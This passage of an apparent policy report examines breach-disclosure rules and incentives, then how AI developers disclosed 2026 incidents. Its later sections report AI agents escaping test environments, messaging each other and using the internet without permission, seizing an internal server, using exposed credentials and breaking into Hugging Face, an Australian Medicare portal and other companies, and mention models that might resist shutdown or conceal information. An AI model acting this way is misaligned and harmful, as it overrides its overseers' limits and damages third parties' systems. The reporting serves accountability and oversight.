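CIRCIA's duties don't bind anyone until CISA issues a final rule. The agency expected to do so in September 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). That month, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), from the law firm Covington, noted that CISA had still not announced a publication date, four years after Congress passed the law.

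### What makes a breach material

Item 1.05 applies only to material incidents. Under the Supreme Court rulings that the SEC (2023) cited when it adopted the rule, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would matter to a reasonable investor's decision, or if it would significantly change the "total mix" of information available.

The share of its value that a company loses to a breach depends partly on its size. A breach that costs $50 million would take 5% off the value of a company worth $1 billion, but only 0.025% off one worth $200 billion, even if the same number of people had their data leaked.

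The SEC told companies that, when deciding whether a breach is material, they should consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the possibility of lawsuits and investigations, as well as its cost. A theft from a company's cloud provider can also be material to the company, because it doesn't matter who owns the hacked systems.

Some companies and trade groups asked for a numerical trigger, such as a loss above a set percentage of revenue. The SEC refused because an incident can matter to investors without crossing any financial threshold, for instance by damaging the company's reputation. That is a fair objection, but outsiders could check a number much more easily. The average fall in share price after a breach is smaller than many ordinary price movements, so a company can often argue, in good faith or bad, that its breach was immaterial.

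### From discovery to filing

Item 1.05 works in four steps:

1. The company discovers an incident. The four-day clock doesn't start yet.
2. It gathers information and decides whether the incident is material. It must do this "without unreasonable delay".
3. If the incident is material, the company has four business days to file a Form 8-K. The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company.
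4. If the company doesn't yet have some of this information, it says so and amends the filing later.

The second step has no fixed limit. Suppose that a company discovers a breach on Monday 5 October 2026. Its deadline depends on when it decides that the breach is material:

| Date of the decision | Filing due | Time since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 October | Friday 9 October | 4 days |
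| Thursday 15 October | Wednesday 21 October | 16 days |
| Monday 30 November | Friday 4 December | 60 days |

All three filings would meet the four-day limit. Coupang filed with the SEC 29 days after learning of its breach, which would have broken a limit that ran from discovery. Whether it broke the actual limit depends on when Coupang decided, or should have decided, that the breach was material.

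The SEC didn't start the clock at discovery because a company usually can't tell on the first day whether an incident is serious, and a rule that forced it to file anyway would produce many false alarms. The SEC also tried to prevent companies from stalling that judgment by giving examples of unreasonable delay. A company may not put off a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene. It also may not rewrite its procedures during an incident to allow more time for assessing severity, or change the criteria for telling management.

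A company can't delay disclosure until its investigation is finished if it already knows enough to tell that the incident is material. The SEC's example was an intrusion into a company's "crown jewels", which the company may be able to recognize as material before it knows the full extent. Yahoo's staff used the same phrase for the data that hackers stole in 2014, so under this rule Yahoo would have struggled to justify almost two years of silence.

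These limits are hard to enforce from outside. The SEC's original proposal would have made companies state when they discovered the incident, but the final rule requires only the "material aspects" of the incident's timing. Without the discovery date, readers can't calculate the delay. To challenge a late decision, the SEC would need internal records of what the company knew and when, and lawyers have reasons to keep those records short.

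The SEC also softened the consequences of missing the deadline. A limited safe harbour protects companies from liability under the main US rule against securities fraud solely for failing to file on time. Companies that file late also keep the right to use a shorter form for selling new shares. They remain liable for false statements in the filing, which encourages accuracy, but the leniency about late filing keeps F, the penalty for silence in the concealment rule, lower than it could be.

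### The national-security delay

A company can't postpone its filing just because the police are investigating or because it hasn't yet removed the intruder. Many companies asked the SEC for such exceptions, partly because a public filing might warn the attacker. The SEC replied that companies don't have to reveal technical details that would hinder their response, and that investors' need to know justified the remaining risk.

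The main exception requires the US Attorney General to decide that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and to tell the SEC so in writing. The delay then has several stages:

- The first lasts up to 30 days.
- The Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more if the risk continues.
- In extraordinary circumstances, a further extension of up to 60 days is possible, but only for national security.

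These delays can total 120 days, after which the SEC would have to grant any further delay. Other agencies can ask the Attorney General to act, but they can't authorise a delay. In Coupang's case, the company and South Korea's intelligence service gave conflicting accounts of what the government had asked for. The written decision and the time limits address this problem, because a company can't later invent a request that the SEC never received.

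### Voluntary filings

Companies can also announce an incident under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, which covers events they choose to report. In May 2024, an SEC official asked them to use Item 8.01 for incidents that were immaterial or still being assessed, so that investors wouldn't take every filing under Item 1.05 to mean serious damage. If a company later finds the incident material, it must still file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that finding, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity*.

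Most companies then disclosed incidents voluntarily, under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K. In *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), the law firm Greenberg Traurig counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents on the form since April 2024, of which 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05. The Item 1.05 filings tended to give more detail about the affected systems and data.

A voluntary filing lets a company disclose a breach before rumours spread, without conceding that the breach is important. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a company that sells data on SEC filings, describes a 2026 example from Upbound Group, owner of the rental chain Rent-A-Center. Upbound called its incidents "not material" based on the facts it had, and promised to reassess them. River Financial, an Alabama banking company, instead filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026 and amended its filing three times in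 the next five weeks. Its amendments show that a company can meet an early deadline with incomplete information and add the rest later.

The count of 26 to 15 doesn't show that companies are evading the rule. Most incidents probably are immaterial, and some of the shift is relabelling, since companies had previously reported such incidents under Item 1.05. Investors are also better off with a voluntary filing than with none. But these figures cover only disclosed incidents, so we can't use them to determine how many incidents companies judged immaterial and never disclosed, or whether Item 1.05 reduced that number.

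### A weaker threat of enforcement

The threat of enforcement behind Item 1.05 has weakened since the SEC's 2024 settlements over misleading breach disclosures. In November 2025, the agency dropped its remaining claims against SolarWinds and the company's security chief. Those claims concerned what SolarWinds had said about its security before the attack, so dropping them didn't change the law on reporting a breach. Even so, a manager deciding whether to file might reasonably conclude that the SEC had become less eager to bring disclosure cases.

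Financial trade groups have also pressed the SEC to change the rule. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), sent in April, recommended changes to the SEC's disclosure requirements and asked for matching changes to foreign companies' reports on cyber incidents. In September 2026, Merken and Scarcella still listed the four-day duty among current requirements.

### Effects on identity theft

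State notification laws are older than Item 1.05, so researchers have had more time to measure their effects. The laws could reduce identity theft in two ways. Customers who receive a notice can freeze their credit or close accounts, and companies that want to avoid sending one may improve their security.

Researchers can't tell whether disclosure laws reduce breaches just by counting reported ones, because the laws make that number rise even if the true number falls. Romanosky and colleagues instead used identity theft complaints made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, with one observation for each state in each half-year, or 800 in total. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that didn't yet. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

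However, breaches cause only some identity theft. The researchers cite estimates that breaches cause up to 35% of cases with a known cause, which would make the fall in all identity theft about 2%. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, because many victims never complain, and more than half of the victims in one survey didn't know how the thief had got their details. A notice may prompt people to check their accounts and complain about thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide some of the law's benefit.

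Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, examined particular provisions of the laws, using FTC complaints since 2000. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari combined other states into a weighted average whose complaints had followed a similar path beforehand. The gap that opened after the change is the estimated effect:

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
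|---|---|
| Companies must tell a state regulator | About −10% |
| The law also covers encrypted data | About −10% |
| Companies must tell the people whose data leaked | About −3% to −5% |
| Those people can sue | About −3% to −5% |
| Companies must give notice even when they judge the risk of harm to be low | About +5% |

On these figures, telling a regulator does more good than telling customers alone. Regulators can investigate a breach and recover money for its victims, while a customer who receives a letter may do nothing. The rise after low-risk notices is harder to interpret. People may ignore warnings when they receive too many, or they may complain more because the notices alarm them. States that adopt one provision often change others around the same time, so the estimate for each provision is less certain than it appears in the table.

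It is also unclear whether the laws made companies more secure. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports significantly fewer breaches at companies after states adopted the laws, but other researchers using a similar method found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. Both results depend on counts of known breaches, which the laws affect.

The theory that customers punish breached companies may be wrong too. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no fall in revenue at 302 stores after their owner disclosed a large breach. That is only one retailer, but if its customers are typical, fear of losing sales gives companies little reason to improve security or to hide breaches. Lawsuits, regulators and investors would then be more likely causes of concealment.

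### Whether the laws made managers hide other news

Breach notification laws may have led managers to withhold other bad news. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, used the staggered adoption of state laws to study crashes in companies' share prices. They found that the risk of a crash rose after a state introduced its law. The researchers think managers withheld other bad news because they feared that investors would overreact if it came out alongside a breach they had to announce. When managers can't hold the news back any longer, it all comes out at once and the share price falls sharply.

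This evidence is indirect, since the researchers inferred the hoarding from share prices. The laws could also have caused more crashes without any hoarding, if some share prices fell suddenly when companies had to announce breaches they would otherwise have kept secret. Knowing whether the crashes followed breach announcements or other bad news would help separate the two explanations.

Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, found a benefit to shareholders from the same kind of laws. The cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding a company's shares, fell on average after the laws passed. They argue that managers had reduced their companies' exposure to cyberattacks. Both findings could be right if the laws made companies safer on average but made the remaining bad news come out more abruptly. Neither finding shows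 how often companies concealed breaches.

### Why a duty to report needs checks

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models a law that requires companies to report breaches to a regulator. Each company decides how much to spend on security and, if it detects a breach, whether to report it. Some breaches go undetected. The regulator then audits some of the companies and fines any that have an unreported breach.

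The company's choice follows the concealment rule, with p as the chance of an audit and F as the fine. L, the cost of disclosure, includes paperwork as well as damage to the company's reputation. An audit that exposes the breach costs the company L too, so D equals L, and silence is cheaper only if the chance of an audit is below L/(L + F). If there are no audits, p is zero and silence costs nothing, however large the fine. The company then reports only if disclosure is free. A regulator can make up for rare audits with large fines, but the fines have to be very large:

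| Fine compared with cost of disclosure | Minimum chance of an audit |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 20% |
| 19 times as large | 5% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

Laube and Böhme applied the first row to Germany, which had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012. The regulator would need to audit 40,000 of them in each period, which few governments would pay for.

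Companies are also more likely to disclose a breach if doing so costs them less. If the fine for concealment is $10 million, a company that would lose $10 million by reporting has a financial reason to report only if the chance of an audit is at least 50%. For a company that would lose only $1 million, the chance needs to be about 9%. This is a reason to let companies report confidentially to a regulator. CIRCIA, for example, requires the government to anonymise what companies report before publishing it. But confidential reports don't warn customers or investors.

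The model understates how much companies would report without audits. Hackers, customers and journalists also expose breaches, so a company that stays silent usually runs some risk of being caught even without an audit. Laube and Böhme note that California's law led to many reports, which they attribute to companies having little to fear from compensation claims. The model also leaves out any extra anger at a cover-up, which would give companies another reason to report. On the other hand, it assumes that an audit finds every breach, and real auditors would miss some.

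### Concealment and ignorance look alike

An auditor who finds an unreported breach can't easily tell whether the company hid it or never noticed. Laube and Böhme assume that companies miss 20% of breaches, which they consider optimistic. At that rate, if 100 companies suffer a breach and half of the 80 that detect it stay silent, 60 breaches go unreported. If the regulator audits half of those 60 companies, it finds 20 that concealed a breach and 10 that didn't know about one. In the model, all 30 pay the same fine.

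If the threat of audits deters all concealment, all 80 companies that detected a breach report it. The audits then uncover only 10 unreported breaches, all at companies that didn't know they had been breached, so the only companies fined are ones that concealed nothing.

Fining companies for not reporting breaches they hadn't detected gives them a reason to look for intruders. But raising the fine to save on audits also punishes honest companies more harshly, and may push them to spend more on security than it is worth. If the regulator excused every company that claimed ignorance, companies that had concealed breaches would claim it too, and others would have less reason to look. Laube and Böhme conclude that breach disclosure laws benefit society only if disclosure costs little, companies detect most breaches, attacks spread easily between companies and the regulator makes good use of what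 it learns.

Real investigators can sometimes do better than the model's auditors, because they can look for evidence that a company knew about a breach as well as evidence that the breach happened. That evidence can include security alerts, internal messages and payments to hackers. At KT, a forensic examination found signs that the company had deleted logs from its infected servers, which is hard to explain if nobody there knew about the malware. An investigation like that takes far longer than checking whether a breach happened, so a regulator could carry out fewer of them.

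## What AI developers gain and lose by disclosing

The evidence that companies conceal breaches comes mainly from listed companies, whose share prices can fall within hours of bad news. Some AI developers are parts of huge listed groups, but others answer to private investors, a few large customers and governments that can order a model offline. AI developers can also gain from disclosing certain incidents, which is rarely true of a shop that has lost its customers' card details. There is very little direct evidence of how investors react to AI incidents, and it suggests a small reaction.

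### Who owns the developer

| Developer | Ownership | When bad news costs the owners most |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta | Part of a listed group | Any trading day, but other businesses cushion the fall |
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Any trading day |
| OpenAI | Private, preparing to list | Before a funding round or the listing |

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. If AI models account for a tenth of such a company's value, and an incident cuts that part's value by 5%, the company's shares fall by 0.5%, which its executives could easily mistake for a normal daily fluctuation.

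Anthropic sells little besides its models, so the same incident would cut its share price by the full 5%. But its outside shareholders have unusually little power over its managers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the board. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns with the interests of other people its conduct affects.

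These arrangements should make it easier for managers to accept a lower share price, but don't remove the temptation to protect it. Amir and colleagues found that companies whose executives held more stock withheld information about more attacks, and founders who control the votes may also own a lot of shares. The trust may also be a weaker check than it appears. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule it.

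### What replaces a daily share price

A private company's valuation matters most when it sells shares. If a company worth $100 billion raises $10 billion, the new investors receive 10/110 of it, or 9.1%. If it first discloses an incident and they value it at only $95 billion, they receive 10/105, or 9.5%. The existing owners give up an extra 0.4% of the company, worth about $0.5 billion. If the company doesn't need money for another year, disclosure costs them nothing yet, and investors may have stopped caring about the incident by then. So the motive to withhold is strongest just before a company raises money. A private company can also tell the investors in a funding round about an incident without telling anyone else.

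A developer can lose more by disclosing an incident when it plans to list its shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. It eventually sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). At a price 1% lower, it would have raised about $935 million less.

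Anthropic therefore had a great deal to lose when it disclosed its first three test intrusions on 30 July. Its disclosure counts against the idea that fear of investors' reactions always keeps companies quiet, but listing shares also gives a company reasons to be open. US law makes a company liable if its prospectus misleads investors by omitting a material fact, even if nobody intended to mislead them. Anthropic also made its disclosure 111 days before it priced its shares, and the same news would probably have done more damage in the final week.

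Large customers can punish a developer faster than shareholders can. Anthropic depends on a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, for much of its revenue (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The company warned investors that its finances could suffer if even one of them left or bought less. A customer of that size can also insist on a contract requiring the developer to report incidents to it. Individual chatbot users have no such bargaining power.

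Governments are also customers of AI developers. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The dispute wasn't about an incident, but it showed how quickly a government can withdraw its business, and developers may hesitate to report incidents to it as a result.

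### OpenAI's silence about a 2023 intrusion

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees at a company-wide meeting that April but didn't tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. The New York Times reported the breach about fifteen months later, in July 2024, based on two anonymous sources. The Star republished the report as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

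According to those sources, executives kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, because they thought the hacker was acting privately and they knew of no link to a foreign government.

The point about customers is reasonable. State notification laws cover personal data, OpenAI had no public shareholders, and nobody outside the company needed to change a password. The point about national security is weaker, because OpenAI was poorly placed to judge who the hacker was working for. The FBI might have found out, but only if OpenAI had reported the intrusion. Some employees worried that China could steal the company's technology in the same way. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to prevent such theft.

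Neither reason concerns investors. Executives may still have been thinking of investors, who are paying largely for the design of a developer's models, but no public evidence shows that they were.

The secret also lasted longer than a simple calculation would predict. If 100 employees had each independently had a 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance of a leak would have been 87%. But employees may have felt loyal to the company or feared for their jobs. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, by his account for leaking other information. He argued that the dismissal was politically motivated, and the company denied that his security concerns had led to it. Colleagues who heard his account had a new reason to keep quiet, whatever the real cause of his dismissal.

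### Costs that most breached companies don't face

A retailer can usually stay open after announcing that a database was stolen, but a government may order an AI developer to stop selling its product. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026 after a Commerce Department order over a disputed flaw. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find the same ones without anyone bypassing their safeguards. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability to find such vulnerabilities as normal for any model built to write secure code.

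Such an order can cost far more than a dip in the share price. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $630 million a week. An order that stopped half its sales would cost about $315 million a week. A developer that expects its report to lead to such an order has a strong motive to stay silent, even if its investors would forgive the incident.

Developers share the cost of new regulation. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping new rules that would hurt its own business, Ortutay reports. If one developer's disclosure led to rules that cost five developers $1 billion each, the developer that disclosed would bear only a fifth of the total, so it would have less reason to stay silent than its rivals would like. But those rivals would also get most of the benefit of its warning,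 and it has no financial reason to take that benefit into account. One developer's bad news may also affect another's share price. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, expected that a negative disclosure in either Anthropic's or OpenAI's prospectus would immediately affect how investors saw the other company.

A detailed report may also help rivals by revealing how a developer trains or tests its models. If a model has harmed somebody, the report may become evidence in a lawsuit. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the losses from a catastrophic incident. A developer without enough insurance would have to pay the uninsured losses itself, which makes any written admission riskier.

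### What a developer can gain

Anthropic courts business customers by presenting itself as careful about safety. Reporting its own incidents supports that image, but having outsiders expose one would badly damage it. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how the company published details of its response in September 2026 and introduced a monitoring system for business customers at the same time. Customers who read about the incidents could therefore also read about a product meant to reassure them.

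Disclosure can also hurt a company more if it has a good reputation, as seemed to happen to the breached companies that scored well on protecting personal data. If customers buy from Anthropic because they think it is safer than its rivals, it may lose more of them than a rival would over the same incident.

An incident can also advertise what a model can do. In March 2026, Anthropic left unpublished drafts in an unsecured data store, including some that described an unreleased model. The company played down the importance of the exposed material, but when Fortune (2026) contacted it, the company confirmed that it was testing a new model, which it called a "step change" in ability. In a more serious incident, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies and then stopped of its own accord, which Google presented as a safety success, according to Terzo (2026) in *Google Says Gemini Hacked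 3 Companies on Its Own*.

In the concealment rule, good publicity lowers the net cost of disclosure, as customers' trust does. If the publicity were worth more than the disclosure cost, the company would be better off disclosing the incident even if nobody else could discover it.

But the benefit of disclosure depends on the kind of incident. A story about a powerful model that its developer caught in time may attract customers, but one about careless staff or monitoring that failed for months probably won't. If developers choose what to disclose, the public may therefore hear too much about impressive models and too little about poor management. Nobody seems to have tested this, and doing so would be hard without access to the incidents that developers didn't disclose.

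Developers may also hope to influence future rules. If lawmakers copy the reports that a company already publishes, that company will spend little to comply while its rivals have to catch up. This gain is plausible but hard to measure, and being outspoken has political risks. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

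### What Anthropic told investors about incidents

Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages (28%) to risks, according to Ortutay. SpaceX, which also develops AI, devoted 38 of more than 250. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) describes Anthropic's warning that a harmful event could bring lawsuits and regulatory action, damage the company's reputation and drive customers away.

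This confirms that the company thinks it has a lot to lose from an incident. It is weaker evidence of a motive to conceal one, because silence would prevent only the losses that depend on other people finding out. The number of pages is also a poor measure of candour, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Many news reports emphasised the warnings of catastrophe, but Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

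The SEC had penalised Unisys for describing attacks as a possibility when hackers had already breached its systems. Parts of Anthropic's prospectus are similarly general. One passage on models that might resist being shut down or conceal information identifies no specific model, incident or test, according to EconoTimes. Elsewhere, Anthropic admitted that people had already circumvented its safeguards, as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports. The comparison with Unisys is also somewhat unfair. Anthropic had published accounts of its test intrusions months earlier, so its investors, unlike Unisys's, could look up the details.

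At least one analyst thought such details would matter to investors. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes advised them to check the prospectus for material safety incidents. Rolfes saw failures by AI agents more as an operational risk than as a science-fiction problem, one that could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs and a loss of customers' trust.

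### How investors reacted in 2026

Google is the clearest case because its parent company, Alphabet, was already publicly traded when it disclosed the Gemini intrusions in September, four months after they happened during a test. *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved* (Holloway, 2026) reported no reaction, and a German report, *Alphabet profitiert trotz KI-Sicherheitsdebatte* (2026), said the shares rose even though Google also faced a privacy fine. Investors don't appear to have punished either the incident or the delay. But a share can rise and still do worse than the market, so the abnormal return could have been negative.

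Anthropic disclosed its intrusions before its shares began trading, so there is no share price that could show the effect. Bets on prediction markets offer a rough substitute. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on its third-quarter results. If people were already placing such bets in July, a researcher could try the same method on the intrusions.

Since the listing, Anthropic's share price has moved too much for a small effect from disclosure to be visible. It fell by as much as 13.6% during trading on 24 November (东方财富网, *Anthropic股价跌幅一度扩大至13.6% 市值失守1万亿美元关口*, 2026) and rose 7.1% on 3 December. Between those dates, the company said it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards (Associated Press, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Investors evidently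 didn't abandon the company over a costly safety decision. But Anthropic was disclosing a delay rather than an incident, and its new findings on cryptography were also in the news that week.

The closest event studies measure how investors react to news of AI capabilities rather than AI incidents. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines abnormal returns around the release of new models. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines news about AI agents and finds that, in February 2026, share prices fell most at companies whose revenue the technology directly threatened. These results suggest that investors' reactions to incidents may be hard to interpret. If a model escapes from a test, investors learn both that its developer lost control of it and that it is very capable, which could push the developer's share price in opposite directions.

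A proper event study would also need many more incidents than the handful that listed AI developers have disclosed so far. If these developers' three-day abnormal returns vary as much as those in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample of ordinary breaches, a researcher would need about 180 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.8%.

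## How AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems during tests or training. Where the dates are known, the developer usually took far longer to notice an intrusion than to report it. In the clearest example of withholding, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had broken into a government website in Australia and took at least four weeks to tell the government. There is good evidence that OpenAI's procedures were poor, but no direct evidence that it stayed quiet to protect its investors.

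| Incident | Intrusion | Developer discovers it | Developer tells the victim | Public learns of it | Who broke the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
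| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | – | By 9 September | Anthropic |
| Google and three companies | May | – | – | September | Google, after a newspaper asked |

Of the three developers in the table, only Anthropic announced an intrusion before a victim, a government or a newspaper had raised it.

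### OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face

OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

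In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI described how it discovered its models' role in the Hugging Face breach. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, which staff linked to a test. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and, in its own investigation, found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its models' role the next day.

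OpenAI has an interest in showing that it didn't know earlier, but Hugging Face took part in the conversations on 17 and 20 July and could have contradicted this account. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after the threat had ended and the FBI already knew about it.

OpenAI took only a day to go from suspicion to a public announcement, but this is weak evidence that it discloses incidents willingly, because it probably couldn't have kept the incident secret. Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack and had a clue that pointed to OpenAI. In the earlier example, a 90% chance of exposure would make silence cost $3.6 billion on average, compared with $1 billion for disclosure, so even a company that cared only about money would disclose.

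The announcement was also incomplete, as OpenAI acknowledged by calling its findings preliminary. OpenAI first described one of the models as "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a product that would soon go on sale. A week later, it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. In the same update, OpenAI disclosed that the models had used login details for four accounts on four other services during the incident, and for a few more accounts during other tests. It said it would keep notifying the owners of those services directly.

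These corrections show how reporting in stages can work. The first version alerted security staff elsewhere early, and OpenAI added to it as it learned more. But the first version also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity and left out several earlier warnings, which the public learned about five weeks later.

### The warnings OpenAI had before July's intrusion

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times before the models reached Hugging Face's systems in July. The table draws on the company's technical report, except for the response in late May, which comes from *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

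| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Let the test continue |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity on the research network, which they traced to a test | Advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal software server | Took the server offline and fixed some of its weaknesses; tests resumed on 7 July |

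Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on warning signs. The company's response to the June alert is better described as a failure to act than as a missed sign, because the monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified the cause but judged it safe to carry on.

By 5 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had compromised its own systems. The next day it reported the flaw to the maker of the server's software, the outsider who most needed to know, but it did not tell the public. Not telling the public was reasonable at the time, because OpenAI knew of no outside victim and announcing an unpatched flaw could have helped other attackers.

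On 26 May, agents had used six Hugging Face users' access tokens, which someone had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI's report doesn't indicate that anyone at the company noticed at the time. If nobody did, the company wasn't withholding anything from those users, but an earlier investigation might have found something to tell them. OpenAI found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July breach.

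OpenAI's August report had already disclosed that its agents misused some Hugging Face accounts in May. In September, news stories described researchers who had traced suspicious activity there back to the same month. The researchers may have added details, but they weren't the first to reveal the misuse.

Information seems to have stopped moving up the hierarchy at OpenAI, much as it did at Yahoo and Unisys. According to the company's report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know in early July about the agents' messages to one another or understand why they mattered. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That estimate deserves some caution because nobody can test it on the original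 event and it makes OpenAI's new safeguards look good.

Still, OpenAI published a great deal that reflected badly on it. It had used outside lawyers and hired investigators to assist them, an arrangement that often leads breached companies to write nothing down, but it published a report of more than 30 pages with a timeline. OpenAI may have had less to gain than most companies from leaving things out, because Hugging Face had its own records and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, were preparing an independent account.

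The report withheld one detail, the name of a company whose service the agents used, and called the company "Organization 1". According to the earlier update, OpenAI was notifying the owners of such services directly, so the company and the public were probably given different facts. The company needed to know that agents had misused a customer's account, but the public could understand the incident without the company's name.

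### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

The dates come mainly from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Australia's minister for government services released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline. By Australian dates, 97 days passed between the intrusion and the public announcement:

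| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 September to 24 September | 14 days | OpenAI and, once its staff had read their email, the government |

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI sent its email nearly three months after the intrusion, and many reports said it had waited that long, but for most of that time it doesn't seem to have known there was anything to report. The headline of *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) described the case as one the company "didn't know about for months". The fairer criticism is that OpenAI took at least 29 days to send the email after noticing the incident. The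 documents establish that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, but it may have noticed it earlier.

OpenAI found the Medicare portal intrusion while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face breach. The review covered billions of test and training runs, so it isn't surprising that it took weeks to reach one from June. When OpenAI published its long report on Hugging Face on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare intrusion for two weeks, but neither the Australian government nor the public had heard about it. The omission didn't make the report false, since the report was about a different incident, but a reader could easily have assumed that OpenAI had by then told everyone whose systems its models had broken into.

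OpenAI finally sent a five-paragraph email, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarises reporting by the Guardian and others. It went to an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI explained fairly frankly that its model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and had read some of the server's internal files. It offered to brief the agency's security staff and provide evidence.

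The delay mattered because the flaw was still there, and anyone else who found it could have used it too. Services Australia's staff confirmed that it existed on 15 September, so for at least 29 days OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government server that the server's owner didn't. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had reported a flaw to a software company within a day.

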